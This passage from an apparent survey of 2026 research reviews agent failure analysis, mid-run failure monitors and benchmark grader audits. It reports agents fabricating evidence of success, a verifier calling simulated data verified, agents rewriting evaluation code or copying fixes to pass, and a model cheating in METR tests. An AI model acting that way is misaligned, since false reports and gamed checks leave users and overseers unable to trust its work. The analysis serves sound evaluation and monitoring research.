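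At step 6 the agent tried to create a branch, a separate line of work in Git, and began building the site. The annotators marked this as lock-in. From step 7 to step 22 it wrote every page in the wrong folder without getting an error message. At step 23 it tried to add the files to Git and got an error saying that the folder was not a repository. The window for recovery had lasted four steps, and the first sign of trouble came 21 steps after the decisive error. At step 3, a command that prints the current folder would have exposed the problem, much as counting distinct rows would have in the factory case.

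Git normally reports an error when someone tries to create a branch outside a repository, but the published record shows no output at step 6. The terminal may not have passed the message on to the agent. If it had, the first sign of a problem would have appeared 17 steps earlier, so the recorded time of that sign depends partly on what the scaffold shows the agent.

Zhao and colleagues attribute 58% of decisive errors to misuse of information that the agent already had, 33% to missing knowledge or skill, and 9% to outside obstacles. The largest group in the first category is false assumptions about the task or the computer, which make up 31% of all decisive errors.

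In one such case, an agent had to create a shared folder and tried to use sudo, a program that grants administrator rights. The command failed with an error message that sudo was not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. Its next command created the folder without sudo and then, only if that worked, called sudo for a second job. The same error message therefore meant that the folder now existed, but the agent misread it as another refusal and created the folder somewhere else. Its final check of the access settings found no problem because it relied on the same false assumption and looked at the wrong folder.

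### What agents do after an error

Most failed runs continued well past lock-in. The annotators assigned each one to the behaviour that took up most of its remaining steps:

| Behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
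| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success on fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Fabrication also occurred alongside the other behaviours and appeared in 26% of failed runs. In 84% of those runs, it began at or after lock-in. An agent's claim of success is therefore least trustworthy late in a run that has gone wrong, when a user without a test suite would most need an honest report.

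Errors were also common in successful runs, 71% of which recovered from at least one. Including the failed runs, roughly 1,600 runs had an error, and about 27% of these succeeded. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with twelve for unsuccessful attempts.

Error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But the agent acted on a signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends more on whether the agent responds to a warning than on whether one appears.

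The comparison favours the successful runs, because they never lock in and can respond at any point. In a failed run, only responses before lock-in count, and the first sign often came after it. A fairer test would count responses within the same number of steps after a warning in both groups. Some of the 55-point gap would probably remain because it is so large, but its present size is a poor guide to how many runs better responses would save.

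### Noticing a mistake and repairing it

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents notice their own first mistake. The study covers 2,518 runs: 1,851 from Terminal-Bench, 565 from SWE-bench (fixing reported problems in real software) and 102 from BixBench (analysing biological data). People marked the first mistake in each run. Language models then read the agent's later reasoning and judged whether the agent ever acknowledged going wrong.

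In 38.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, the agent never acknowledged the first one. It noticed that mistake without a prompt from its surroundings, such as an error message, in only about one run in seven. The agent still solved the task in 30.5% of all runs with a mistake.

Whether an agent noticed its mistake made almost no difference to whether it recovered. On Terminal-Bench, 18% of runs in which the agent noticed its mistake succeeded, compared with 16% of those in which it did not. On SWE-bench, the figure was 76% for both. The benchmarks have to be compared separately because agents noticed their mistakes more often on Terminal-Bench, where they rarely recovered, so pooling the runs makes noticing appear harmful.

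Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to feedback. A failing software test can expose a mistake that the agent's reasoning missed, and a passing test can confirm the repair. This is plausible, but the tasks also differ in other ways, and the team describes its results on recovery and self-detection as directional. If the explanation is right, open-ended research is closer to the benchmark with the worse results, because it has few tests that could confirm a repair. The team also found that agents faked success most often in open-ended, science-like tasks without an automatic check.

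Self-recovery rates appear much higher in the data of Duan and colleagues, who count individual errors. In 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks, they found 1,403 errors and recorded up to three points for each: when it began, when the agent recognized it, and when the agent repaired it. Agents repaired 55% of the errors in desktop tasks and 33% of those in web tasks on their own. They typically recognized an error about one step after it began. The annotators found no moment of recognition for 172 of the 725 repaired errors, because the agent had simply kept working until the problem was resolved.

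Among errors that were repaired, the median repair took two steps on the desktop tasks and three on the web tasks, but some took as many as 78. If unrepaired errors are included, the desktop median is the time by which 91% of the eventual repairs had happened, which is probably much longer than two steps. The web tasks have no such median because fewer than half of their errors were repaired.

Repairing errors also does not guarantee success. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they had repaired every recorded error, compared with 18% when they had repaired some and 21% when they had repaired none. In the 40% that failed despite every recorded error being repaired, either the annotators missed errors or the run failed without a separate, identifiable error.

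After repairing one error, agents repaired 76% of later errors of the same type but 48% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that the earlier repair helps with similar errors. The same pattern would appear if some types of error were easier to repair, because the 76% figure covers only types that the agent had already repaired at least once.

### Contrary evidence in failed runs

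A November 2026 study by Wang and colleagues covers 95 failed runs by teams of agents that divide a task and exchange messages. Most of the runs came from a public collection of failed attempts at web-research questions. For each run, the researchers recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure, the incorrect state it produced, and any evidence that the state was wrong.

The median fault came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of runs, the trajectory contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In one case, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the incorrect state. Usually the agents changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

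The last result needs care because the sample contains only failures, so it excludes runs in which a team removed its error and went on to succeed. Without successful runs for comparison, the figures for unused evidence also cannot measure how often agents use contrary evidence when it is available.

A text search of the raw logs, which does not depend on anyone's judgement of the errors, found that a content filter at the model provider blocked a request and stopped the work in 26 of 58 runs by one of the agent teams. In 25 of these, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The crash occurred in the coordinating agent, but the collection's human annotators labelled a different agent as the cause of 21 of the 25 failures. A developer who trusted these labels might try to improve the web-browsing agent when the scaffold needed fixing.

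### Four meanings of "error"

The four teams label different things:

| Study | What the annotators mark | What counts as recovery | Who labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | The step that determined the failure | A return to a path that ends in success | A model drafts, two people decide |
| Rahman and colleagues | The first step that was wrong on the evidence available at the time | The run solves the task | Two people, with a third for disagreements; models judge whether the agent noticed |
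| Duan and colleagues | Every incorrect state, often several per run | The incorrect state is gone, even if the task fails | Two models, then three researchers |
| Wang and colleagues | The earliest fault that led to the failure | The incorrect state is gone | One model |

In the silent directory change, the location of the first error depends on the definition. Zhao and colleagues place it at step 2. Duan and colleagues would probably agree, since the agent was in the wrong folder from then on. Rahman and colleagues count a step as wrong only if it changes something, is a bad choice given what the agent knows, and leads away from a solution. The agent had no sign at step 2 that the command had failed, so they might place the first mistake at step 6, where it began to build without checking. Wang and colleagues could place it at step 1 if the plan already contained the wrong assumption. They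 also measure delay up to the step where the agents give their failing answer or the run ends, so the message at step 23 would not end the delay.

Such differences appear in the results. Zhao and colleagues found errors in 71% of successful Terminal-Bench runs, while Rahman and colleagues found a first mistake in only 23%. Zhao's team marked a decisive error in every failed run, but Rahman's team found no single turning point in 43% of failed Terminal-Bench runs, where the failure built up gradually or no step clearly broke their rule. If Rahman's team is right, many of the decisive errors behind the median of step 7 were chosen somewhat arbitrarily from several weak steps.

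Rahman and colleagues also report a median first mistake at step 7 on Terminal-Bench. Their runs come from CodeTracer too, so the two studies share much of their data and do not independently confirm each other. The recovery rates in these studies are lower than the 55% that Duan and colleagues report, but the results are compatible because an agent can repair an error and still fail the task.

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest test of whether two definitions agree. In 88 of the 95 runs, they compared the earliest fault they found with the decisive step that people had already marked. The two matched in 40 runs. The fault came later in 11 and earlier in 37, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the false assumption on which the agents later acted. In 34 of the 95 runs, the team also recorded a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure, so correcting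 the first might not have been enough.

### How far the labels can be trusted

Annotators who know that a run failed will look for a step to blame, and may find one that would have seemed harmless at the time. Rahman and colleagues guard against this with a rule based on what the agent could have known. None of the four studies confirmed that a step was decisive, which would require correcting it and rerunning the agent from that point several times to see whether it succeeds more often.

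The annotators who labelled the BixBench runs saw the correct answer next to the agent's. In open-ended research there is no known correct answer, so annotators would not be able to sort the runs into successes and failures first. They could still mark steps that contradicted the available evidence, but they could not tell which of these steps had led to a wrong conclusion.

Language models also helped label all four datasets. Rahman and colleagues tested how well six models could find the first mistake that people had marked in a completed run. On Terminal-Bench, the best model identified the exact step in 32% of failed runs. Claude Opus 4.6, which drafted the labels for Zhao and colleagues, did so in 25% and came within three steps in 42%. The task was to find the first mistake rather than the decisive error, but the result suggests that the quality of the July labels depends heavily on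 how carefully people corrected the drafts.

The two annotators in that study agreed closely on the timestamps, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.94 (0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Rahman and colleagues report 0.73 for the position of the first mistake. The higher figure is weak evidence of better labels, because it comes from a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, and because two people who start from the same draft may agree by accepting the same errors. Having some annotators work without the draft would show how much it raises agreement. Wang and colleagues had no human annotators and so report no agreement between people, which makes their labels the least certain of the four.

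The Terminal-Bench runs came from 2025 models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the 21 combinations of model and scaffold passed between 19% and 45% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 passed 82% on a later version of the benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0. Agents have probably also become better at correcting their own errors. On desktop tasks where all three models tested by Duan and colleagues made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 44% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64%, though the typical repair still took two steps. A newer agent may therefore fail less often and recover more often than the July figures suggest. The errors that remain could be harder to see.

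All these delays are measured in steps, and, as in the factory run, a step does not take a fixed amount of time. The studies also define steps differently, so their delays are not comparable. Zhao and colleagues count one piece of reasoning and one action as a step, while in most of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, a step is one message from any member of a team.

Giving an error's position as a share of the run creates another problem, because the length of a failed run depends on how the agent fails. Suppose two agents make their decisive error at step 7 and lock in at step 9. One gives up two steps later, and the other spends 21 more steps repairing the wrong problem. The error comes 64% of the way through the first run and 23% of the way through the second.

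## Tests of monitors on unfinished runs

A monitor has to judge a run before it ends, whereas the annotators in the previous section could read the whole run. An alarm during the run can still save the result, or at least save some money. In the factory example, a monitor flagged the copied rows at step 12, eight steps before the agent submitted its predictions.

### How researchers test a monitor

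Researchers usually test a monitor on recorded runs. They show it the first *t* steps without the outcome, note whether it raises an alarm, and repeat this with more steps. Recall is the share of failed runs that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that it flags. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

A monitor's precision falls as failures become rarer. Test sets often contain about as many failures as successes, so precision measured on them can overstate how precise the monitor would be on an agent that rarely fails.

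Some monitors detect whether a run has already gone wrong, and others predict whether it will eventually fail. If the first error in a failed run comes at step 7, an alarm at step 4 is a mistake for the first kind of monitor and a correct prediction for the second.

### Four ways to time an alarm

Suppose a failed run has 40 steps, with the decisive error at step 7 and lock-in at step 12. The table compares three possible alarms and a missed failure. Some monitors also estimate the step where the error occurred, so an alarm at step 20 can point back to step 7.

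| Alarm | Lead time before lock-in | Delay after the error | Distance from named step to labelled error | Share of run elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4, naming step 4 | 8 steps | Alarm precedes the error | 3 steps | 10% |
| Step 9, naming step 9 | 3 steps | 2 steps | 2 steps | 22.5% |
| Step 20, naming step 7 | −8 steps | 13 steps | 0 steps | 50% |
| None | None | None | Left out of the average | Counted as 100% |

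The alarm at step 4 ranks first on both lead time and share of the run, even though it came before anything had gone wrong. The alarm at step 20 ranks first on distance to the labelled error, although it came too late for the agent to recover. The alarm at step 9 ranks first only on the delay after the error, and measuring that delay requires a reliable label for the error.

The share of the run elapsed at the alarm also depends on how long the agent continues afterwards, which is unknown until the run ends.

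### A monitor that reads the requirements

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a language model could recognise lock-in while a run was under way. They extracted 2,659 opening sections, called prefixes, from 300 failed and 300 successful runs in their Terminal-Bench collection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each prefix and judged whether the run had already passed lock-in. One version of the monitor received only the task's name, and the other also received the task's main requirements.

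The monitor had a precision of 82% but missed most failures. Its recall was 18.2% with the task name alone and 28.8% with the requirements. The median lead time was zero, and the monitor flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in. It raised false alarms on 2% to 3% of early prefixes from successful runs.

The low share of early alarms is partly due to the runs themselves. In 39% of the failed runs in the full collection, lock-in came at the same step as the decisive error, so even a perfect monitor could have given an early alarm in only about 61% of failures. The definition of a correct alarm also penalizes early warnings. An alarm between the decisive error and lock-in is the most useful kind, but it lowers the monitor's precision because the run has not yet locked in.

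How much the requirements helped depended on the cause of the error:

| Cause of the decisive error | Recall with task name only | Recall with requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Gap in capability | 12% | 30% |

A monitor can detect a missing program or a broken connection from the agent's behaviour, but it can detect an ignored requirement only if it knows the requirement. This is a problem for open-ended research, because an instruction such as "find out why machines break down" contains few requirements that a monitor could compare with the agent's work.

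### Monitors trained to raise alarms

A model trained as a monitor may do better than a general model with a prompt. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with seven billion parameters to read a run after every step and either let it continue or raise an alarm that identifies the decisive error and the agent responsible. The training data included pairs of run prefixes that differed only by the step containing the error, so the model had to learn to change its verdict at that step.

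The test set had 163 failed and 169 sound runs by teams of agents working on mathematics, programming, and questions that require tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the strongest general model in the comparison.

| | AgentForesight | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs with an alarm, out of 163 | 125 | 142 |
| Failed runs with the exact step named | 97 | 88 |
| Sound runs with a false alarm, out of 169 | 4 | 73 |
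| Average distance from the labelled error | 0.59 steps | 1.77 steps |

The paper does not report the first row directly, but the counts can be calculated from its other scores. By these counts, AgentForesight missed 38 failures and DeepSeek-V4-Pro missed 21. AgentForesight's main advantage is its lower false-alarm rate, 2.37% compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The average distance leaves out missed failures, so AgentForesight's figure of 0.59 steps excludes 38 of the 163 failures. The average also obscures a few large mistakes. AgentForesight named the wrong step in 28 runs and was off by one in 21 of them, so the other seven must have been off by between seven and eight steps on average. The distance concerns only the step the monitor names, so it does not measure how long the monitor took to raise the alarm.

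The team planted most of the errors in mathematics and programming by inserting a mistake into a successful run and keeping the result if the run then failed. This produced all 247 failed programming runs in the full collection and 333 of the 397 failed mathematics runs. AgentForesight scored 79 in programming and 77 in mathematics on a scale of 0 to 100 that combines recall and precision for the exact step, but only 49 on the tool-use tasks, where most errors had occurred naturally. This gap is consistent with planted errors being easier to find, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

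A second test used Who&When, an outside collection of at most 127 failed runs. AgentForesight named the right step in 57.7% of cases, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. These percentages cannot refer to the same number of runs, because in a collection this size the number would have to be a multiple of 26 for the first and a multiple of 21 for the second. The scores probably leave out runs without an alarm. If so, part of AgentForesight's lead may come from raising no alarm on difficult runs. The collection has no successful runs, so the test can't measure false alarms.

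The same group's later monitor, Dream2Discern, predicts whether a run will eventually fail. During training, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly made small changes to the monitor's weights that worsened its predictions, then trained it to predict correctly despite them. On the AgentForesight test set, the larger version reached an AUROC of 0.958 and classified 91.5% of runs correctly. Without these changes during training, AUROC was only 0.003 to 0.031 lower across four comparisons.

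A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. To catch 95% of failures on this test set, the larger version would also have to flag 32% of the runs that did not fail. The AUROC is based on each run's highest score before its last step, so a warning just before the end counts as much as an early one.

The team therefore also reports time-weighted accuracy, which rewards early alarms and penalises missed failures and false alarms. In its timing plots, the team gives a missed failure a detection time of 1, the same as an alarm at the end of the run. On StepShield, a collection of runs in which agents either follow or break a policy, the smaller version had an ordinary accuracy of 90.3% and a time-weighted accuracy of 57.7%. The gap could be due to slow detection or to violations that occurred late in the runs, which a monitor could flag earlier only by guessing.

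Based on the counts in the AgentForesight table, the monitor classified 290 of the 332 runs (87%) correctly. In the later paper's tests on the same number of runs, it classified only 77% correctly. The later tests left out the last step of each run and the agents' recorded thoughts, which may explain the difference.

### What agents admit and what they claim

An agent's reasoning can contain a warning that its run may fail. In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) looked for runs in which an agent acknowledges a conflict but carries on without resolving it. In one run, the agent had to reconstruct a causal network in which a variable, U, had no causes. Its algorithm returned two links pointing into U. The agent noted the contradiction, reversed both links without asking why they had appeared, and failed the task.

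Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged this pattern in 16 of 44 runs on Terminal-Bench 2, and 15 of the 16 failed. Of the 28 runs without a flag, 13 failed. In the failed runs with a flag, the first flag came a median of 84% of the way through, so stopping there would typically have avoided only the last sixth of the run. The model marked passages after reading whole runs, so the experiment does not show that a monitor reading each run as it happened would have flagged the same points.

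The evidence is also limited. In 43 runs by a second model, 75% of flagged runs failed, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thirteen of the 43 runs contained no recorded reasoning for the judge to assess. In the first experiment, counting words such as "however" and "contradicts" worked almost as well as using the judge, and 14 of the 16 runs with the most such words failed.

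A monitor can compare an agent's claims with its evidence without interpreting its reasoning. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) used a program to recalculate the agent's reported total from the tool results it had received. This caught 60% of failures without flagging any of the 63 sound runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised the share of failures caught to 96%. A statistical monitor that looked for unusual behaviour caught 54% of the same failures and flagged 17% of the sound runs.

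With no false alarms in 63 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 4.6%, though a repeat with 64 more sound runs also produced none. The checks work because the tasks have a total to recalculate and a known list of required calls. In open-ended research, a program could trace a number in a report back to the logs, but it could not check in the same way whether the conclusion follows from it. The final total also can't be checked until the agent states it. Dubey's check on the format of tool results can act sooner. It caught 46% of planted corruptions, nearly always within one step, and flagged none of 1,825 sound runs.

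A monitor with a respectable AUROC may still detect few failures when false alarms are limited. On the data collected for AgentForesight, the statistical monitor reached an AUROC of 0.745. But with a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of sound runs, it detected only 4.8% of failures, about what random alarms at that rate would achieve.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

An AUROC can also be high because a monitor recognises hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two repair tasks from Django, a software framework for websites. An agent attempted each task ten times and solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these failure rates, with no data from the run itself, gives every attempt at the easier task a failure risk of 0.1 and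 every attempt at the harder one a risk of 0.9.

AUROC compares every failed run with every successful one. There are ten of each, which makes 100 pairs:

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second task | First task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| First task | Second task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Same task | Same task | 9 + 9 = 18 | 9, because a tie counts as half |

The predictor gets 90 of the 100 points, an AUROC of 0.90. Within each task it gives every attempt the same score, so its AUROC there is exactly 0.50. Its scores show which task is harder but not which attempts at a task will fail.

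In real benchmarks, comparisons within a task almost disappear from the total. If *w* is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same agent and task, then

overall AUROC = *w* × AUROC within tasks + (1 − *w*) × AUROC across tasks.

One collection in the study has 500 tasks with ten runs each, and its *w* is about 0.0007. If a monitor went from guessing to ranking perfectly on pairs from the same task, and its performance on all other pairs stayed the same, its overall AUROC would rise by less than 0.0004. A monitor that recognised failing runs would also do better on pairs from different tasks, so a high overall AUROC is consistent with a monitor being good, but it is not evidence that the monitor is good.

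On 80,036 runs of a software-repair agent, a predictor based only on how often the same model had failed the same task in other runs reached an overall AUROC of 0.945. This predictor needs graded earlier attempts, which a new task does not have. A predictor using only the task's text and the codebase it came from reached 0.598. Task difficulty could therefore account for the published scores of 0.85 to 0.94 in some settings, but how much it contributes depends on what information the monitor can obtain about the task.

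### Retests within the same task

To control for task difficulty, the team compared successful runs only with failed runs by the same model on the same task. They built predictors from visible behaviour, such as message lengths and error words. They also rebuilt a published monitor called Automata and ran the released code of another, EarlyEval.

| Monitor | Point in the run | Overall AUROC | AUROC within tasks |
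|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, three Llama models | After 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Behaviour, three Llama models | After 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Behaviour, Qwen3-Coder-480B | After 2 to 20 turns | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Automata | After 1 turn | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| EarlyEval, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Before the first step | Up to 0.72 | 0.50 |
| EarlyEval, Qwen3-Coder-480B | At the end | Up to 0.77 | Below 0.58 |

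Early monitors mostly had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.55 within tasks. The team also looked for signs of failure in the internal activity of two models with public weights, and found average AUROCs of 0.509 and 0.513. For one of these models, the data ruled out an early AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, but not a weaker signal.

Signals became stronger later in the run for some agents, but they were weaker for more capable agents. Across 17 models on a broader set of tasks, AUROC within tasks fell from 0.83 for the weakest model to 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models differ in more than capability, so this is only an association, but it suggests that results from weak agents may overstate how well a monitor would work on current agents.

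The researchers also found that measuring progress as a share of the run can leak the outcome. A prefix that ends after 25% of a run reveals the run's final length, which is four times the length of the prefix. Final length alone scored 0.614. Automata scored 0.630 at the 25% point, but only 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run.

### When stopping a run pays

A false alarm ends a run that would have succeeded, while a correct alarm saves only the cost of the rest of a failing one. Suppose 100 runs cost $10 each and half succeed, so each success costs $20. A monitor stops 30 of the 50 failing runs and five of the 50 good ones. If it stops them 20% of the way through, it saves $280, and the 45 remaining successes cost $16 each. If it stops them 84% of the way through, it saves $56, and each success costs about $21. A monitor with the same recall and false-alarm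 rate can therefore lower or raise the cost per success, depending on when it stops the runs.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested stopping runs early, using recorded runs of 250 software tasks. They compared this with a policy that used another model's results to choose which tasks to attempt, and counted the tasks solved within a fixed token budget. Adding an early monitor to the task-choosing policy lowered the average number solved by 0.6 to 4.2, but none of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. Stopping runs early without choosing tasks solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than the task-choosing policy.

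In simulations of better monitors that acted after five turns, stopping runs began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, and about 0.93 with five million. When the monitor made more of its mistakes on hard tasks, the required AUROC was 0.90 to 1.00. In a second collection, even a perfect monitor helped only once the budget reached 25 million tokens. The requirement is probably so high partly because the policy has already chosen the most promising tasks, so the tokens saved go to less promising ones.

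These thresholds apply to saving tokens by abandoning runs early, not to judging how good a monitor must be to call a person or prevent an agent from deleting a database, where one correct alarm may be worth many false ones. An alarm can also lead to a repair. Dubey resumed flagged runs from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. This rescued 45% of the failures, compared with 16% in a control that sampled again, and raised overall success from 52% to 73%. The experiment used the checks of claims, which had produced no false alarms, so a less precise monitor might do more harm.

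The policy for choosing tasks relied on another model's record on the same tasks and on average costs calculated from the full set of runs, neither of which is available to a laboratory starting on a new research question.

### Which monitors escape the critique

Differences in task difficulty could explain the results of Automata and EarlyEval as early monitors, because their scores within tasks were close to chance. The same is true of Dubey's statistical monitor, which reached only 0.55 to 0.57 within tasks late in the run. Dubey's checks of claims avoid this problem because they compare a run's statement with evidence from the same run. Strained coherence has not been tested for it. Its data appear to contain one run per task for each model, and hard tasks may produce more conflicts for an agent to mention.

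This critique applies only partly to AgentForesight. A predictor that knows only the task has to guess the step of an error from where errors typically occur. Many failed runs in the test set are also altered copies of successful ones, so both versions have the same task. This helps less with the tool-use tasks, where most failures were natural and task difficulty could distinguish failed runs from sound ones. The runs least open to the critique are therefore mostly those with planted errors.

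StepShield's test set consists of 108 pairs of runs, each with one run that follows the policy and one that breaks it. Dream2Discern scored an AUROC of about 0.94 on it. If both runs in a pair have the same task, a predictor given only the task would score 0.50, so differences between tasks would not explain Dream2Discern's score. But the failures are policy violations, and the score can come from late in the run, so it is not evidence that the monitor can predict early in a run which attempt at a research task will fail.

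The evidence for Zhao and colleagues' prefix monitor is mixed. It rarely raised an alarm before lock-in, which suggests that it was not reacting only to task difficulty, since difficulty is the same for every prefix of a run. However, later prefixes are longer, and length alone could make a monitor more likely to raise an alarm. All 21 combinations of model and scaffold attempted the same 89 tasks, so the researchers could compare prefixes of similar length within each task.

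Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues discuss another partial exception, FailFast–RestartSmart. It is trained by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task, and it raises no alarms in the first 20 steps. Its developers report that it saves 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens at a false-alarm rate of 5%. This result is consistent with signals becoming useful only later in a run, but Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did not retest the system within tasks.

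Such a retest needs several graded attempts at the same task, which are hard to obtain for open-ended research.

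## Audits of tasks, answer keys and graders

Success rates and pass^k depend on the grader marking each run correctly. So do tests of a monitor that compare successful and failed runs of the same task. A faulty grader rejects good work or accepts work that does not deserve credit. Auditors look for such faults by checking the tasks, the answer keys and the recorded runs.

### Wrong answer keys in an airline benchmark

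In one of τ-bench's airline tasks, a customer complains about a delayed flight. The airline's policy allows a compensation certificate only after the customer has changed or cancelled the booking. This customer wants to do neither, so the agent should issue nothing. But the answer key requires a $150 certificate, so an agent that follows the policy fails the task.

The example comes from *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), whose audit led the Princeton team to drop 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the remaining 26 tasks lists other faults, including wrong passenger details, cancellations that the policy forbids, and past dates that make a request impossible to fulfil.

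Faults like these affect each measure differently. Suppose an agent passes each of 26 sound tasks 80% of the time and states 90% confidence after every run. When users reword their requests, its success rate on these tasks falls to 72%. The table adds 24 faulty tasks, which the agent either fails on every run or passes on every run.

| Measure | 26 sound tasks | With 24 tasks that fail every run | With 24 tasks that pass every run |
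|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 42% | 90% |
| pass^5 | 33% | 17% | 65% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Calibration | 0.90 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Tasks that fail on every run make the agent look badly overconfident, while tasks that pass on every run make it look perfectly calibrated. Both kinds raise consistency because their results never change.

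Rabanser and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared all 50 tasks with the 26 sound ones. On the sound tasks, every agent was more accurate and calibration was markedly better, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. They explain the change in calibration the same way. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Agents sometimes pass real faulty tasks. An agent that always solved the 26 sound tasks and never passed a faulty one would score 52% on all 50. One agent on Princeton's page *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* scores 58.8%, so it must have passed at least 14% of its attempts at the faulty tasks. In some of those attempts, it may have passed because it made a mistake, as in the certificate task.

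Cuadron and colleagues repaired the faulty tasks instead of deleting them. After the repairs, success rates rose from 45.3% to 78.9% for GPT-5, from 51.3% to 72.1% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 49.3% to 58.5% for Qwen3-Thinking, an open-weight model. GPT-5 moved from last place to first. The original differences were small for a benchmark of 50 tasks, so the old ranking may have been partly due to chance. The team also added detail to vague customer instructions, which it had found in 31 of the 50 tasks, so clearer instructions may account for some of the gains.

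A separate audit by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found a similar number of faulty tasks, 25 of the 50. Nine contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of only 1.6% on the excluded tasks.

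The evidence that these tasks are faulty is the team's manual check of each one. Wrong keys would be expected to produce such a low figure, but the auditors had begun by looking at tasks that agents almost never solved and tasks where more capable agents did relatively worse. The higher score after excluding these tasks adds little evidence, because excluding the hardest tasks from any benchmark would raise its scores, even if all the keys were right.

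Wrong answer keys also distort validation scores, monitor recall and detection delays. If 5% of the yes-or-no labels in a dataset are wrong at random, a model with a true accuracy of 90% will score about 86% on both validation and test data, so the generalization gap will not reveal the problem. Suppose also that 24 of 100 runs graded as failures were in fact correct. A perfect monitor would raise no alarm in those 24 runs, and its measured recall would be 76%. Those runs would contain no decisive error for annotators to find, so any delay measured from a step they marked would be meaningless.

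### How much of SWE-bench is faulty

In 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed to solve, which are the most likely to have such tests.

The 59.4% corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. Their tests may also have the opposite fault of accepting poor solutions, which an audit of frequently failed problems is unlikely to find. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which the software's maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests.

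OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a later collection of longer software tasks, are broken. This is a share of the whole benchmark, so it is comparable to the 16.4% figure, not the 59.4% one. Since 16.4% is only a minimum, the two audits do not establish which benchmark has more faults. If all the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro reject correct solutions, an honest agent could score at most about 70%, and one that scored 60% would have solved about 86% of the sound tasks.

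### Credit without the intended work

A grader can also pass an agent that has not done the task. *Veritas* (2026), a study of automatic graders, examined τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 24 of its airline tasks, the correct solution changes nothing in the database and the grader does not check which tools the agent called, so an agent that does nothing passes. (The 24 tasks that Princeton dropped are different ones, from the older benchmark.) Such tasks belong in a customer-service benchmark because refusing a request is sometimes right, but their grades do not distinguish an agent that decided to refuse from one that did nothing.

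Kirgis and colleagues collected examples of other shortcuts that require some effort: coding agents copied a fix from the later history of the same codebase, agents reproduced a paper's figures by reading a text file instead of running the scripts, and agents rewrote the evaluation code to report success. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, also found that agents could get high scores on prominent benchmarks without solving the tasks.

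METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gives three estimates of the model's 50% time horizon: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The estimate depends on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

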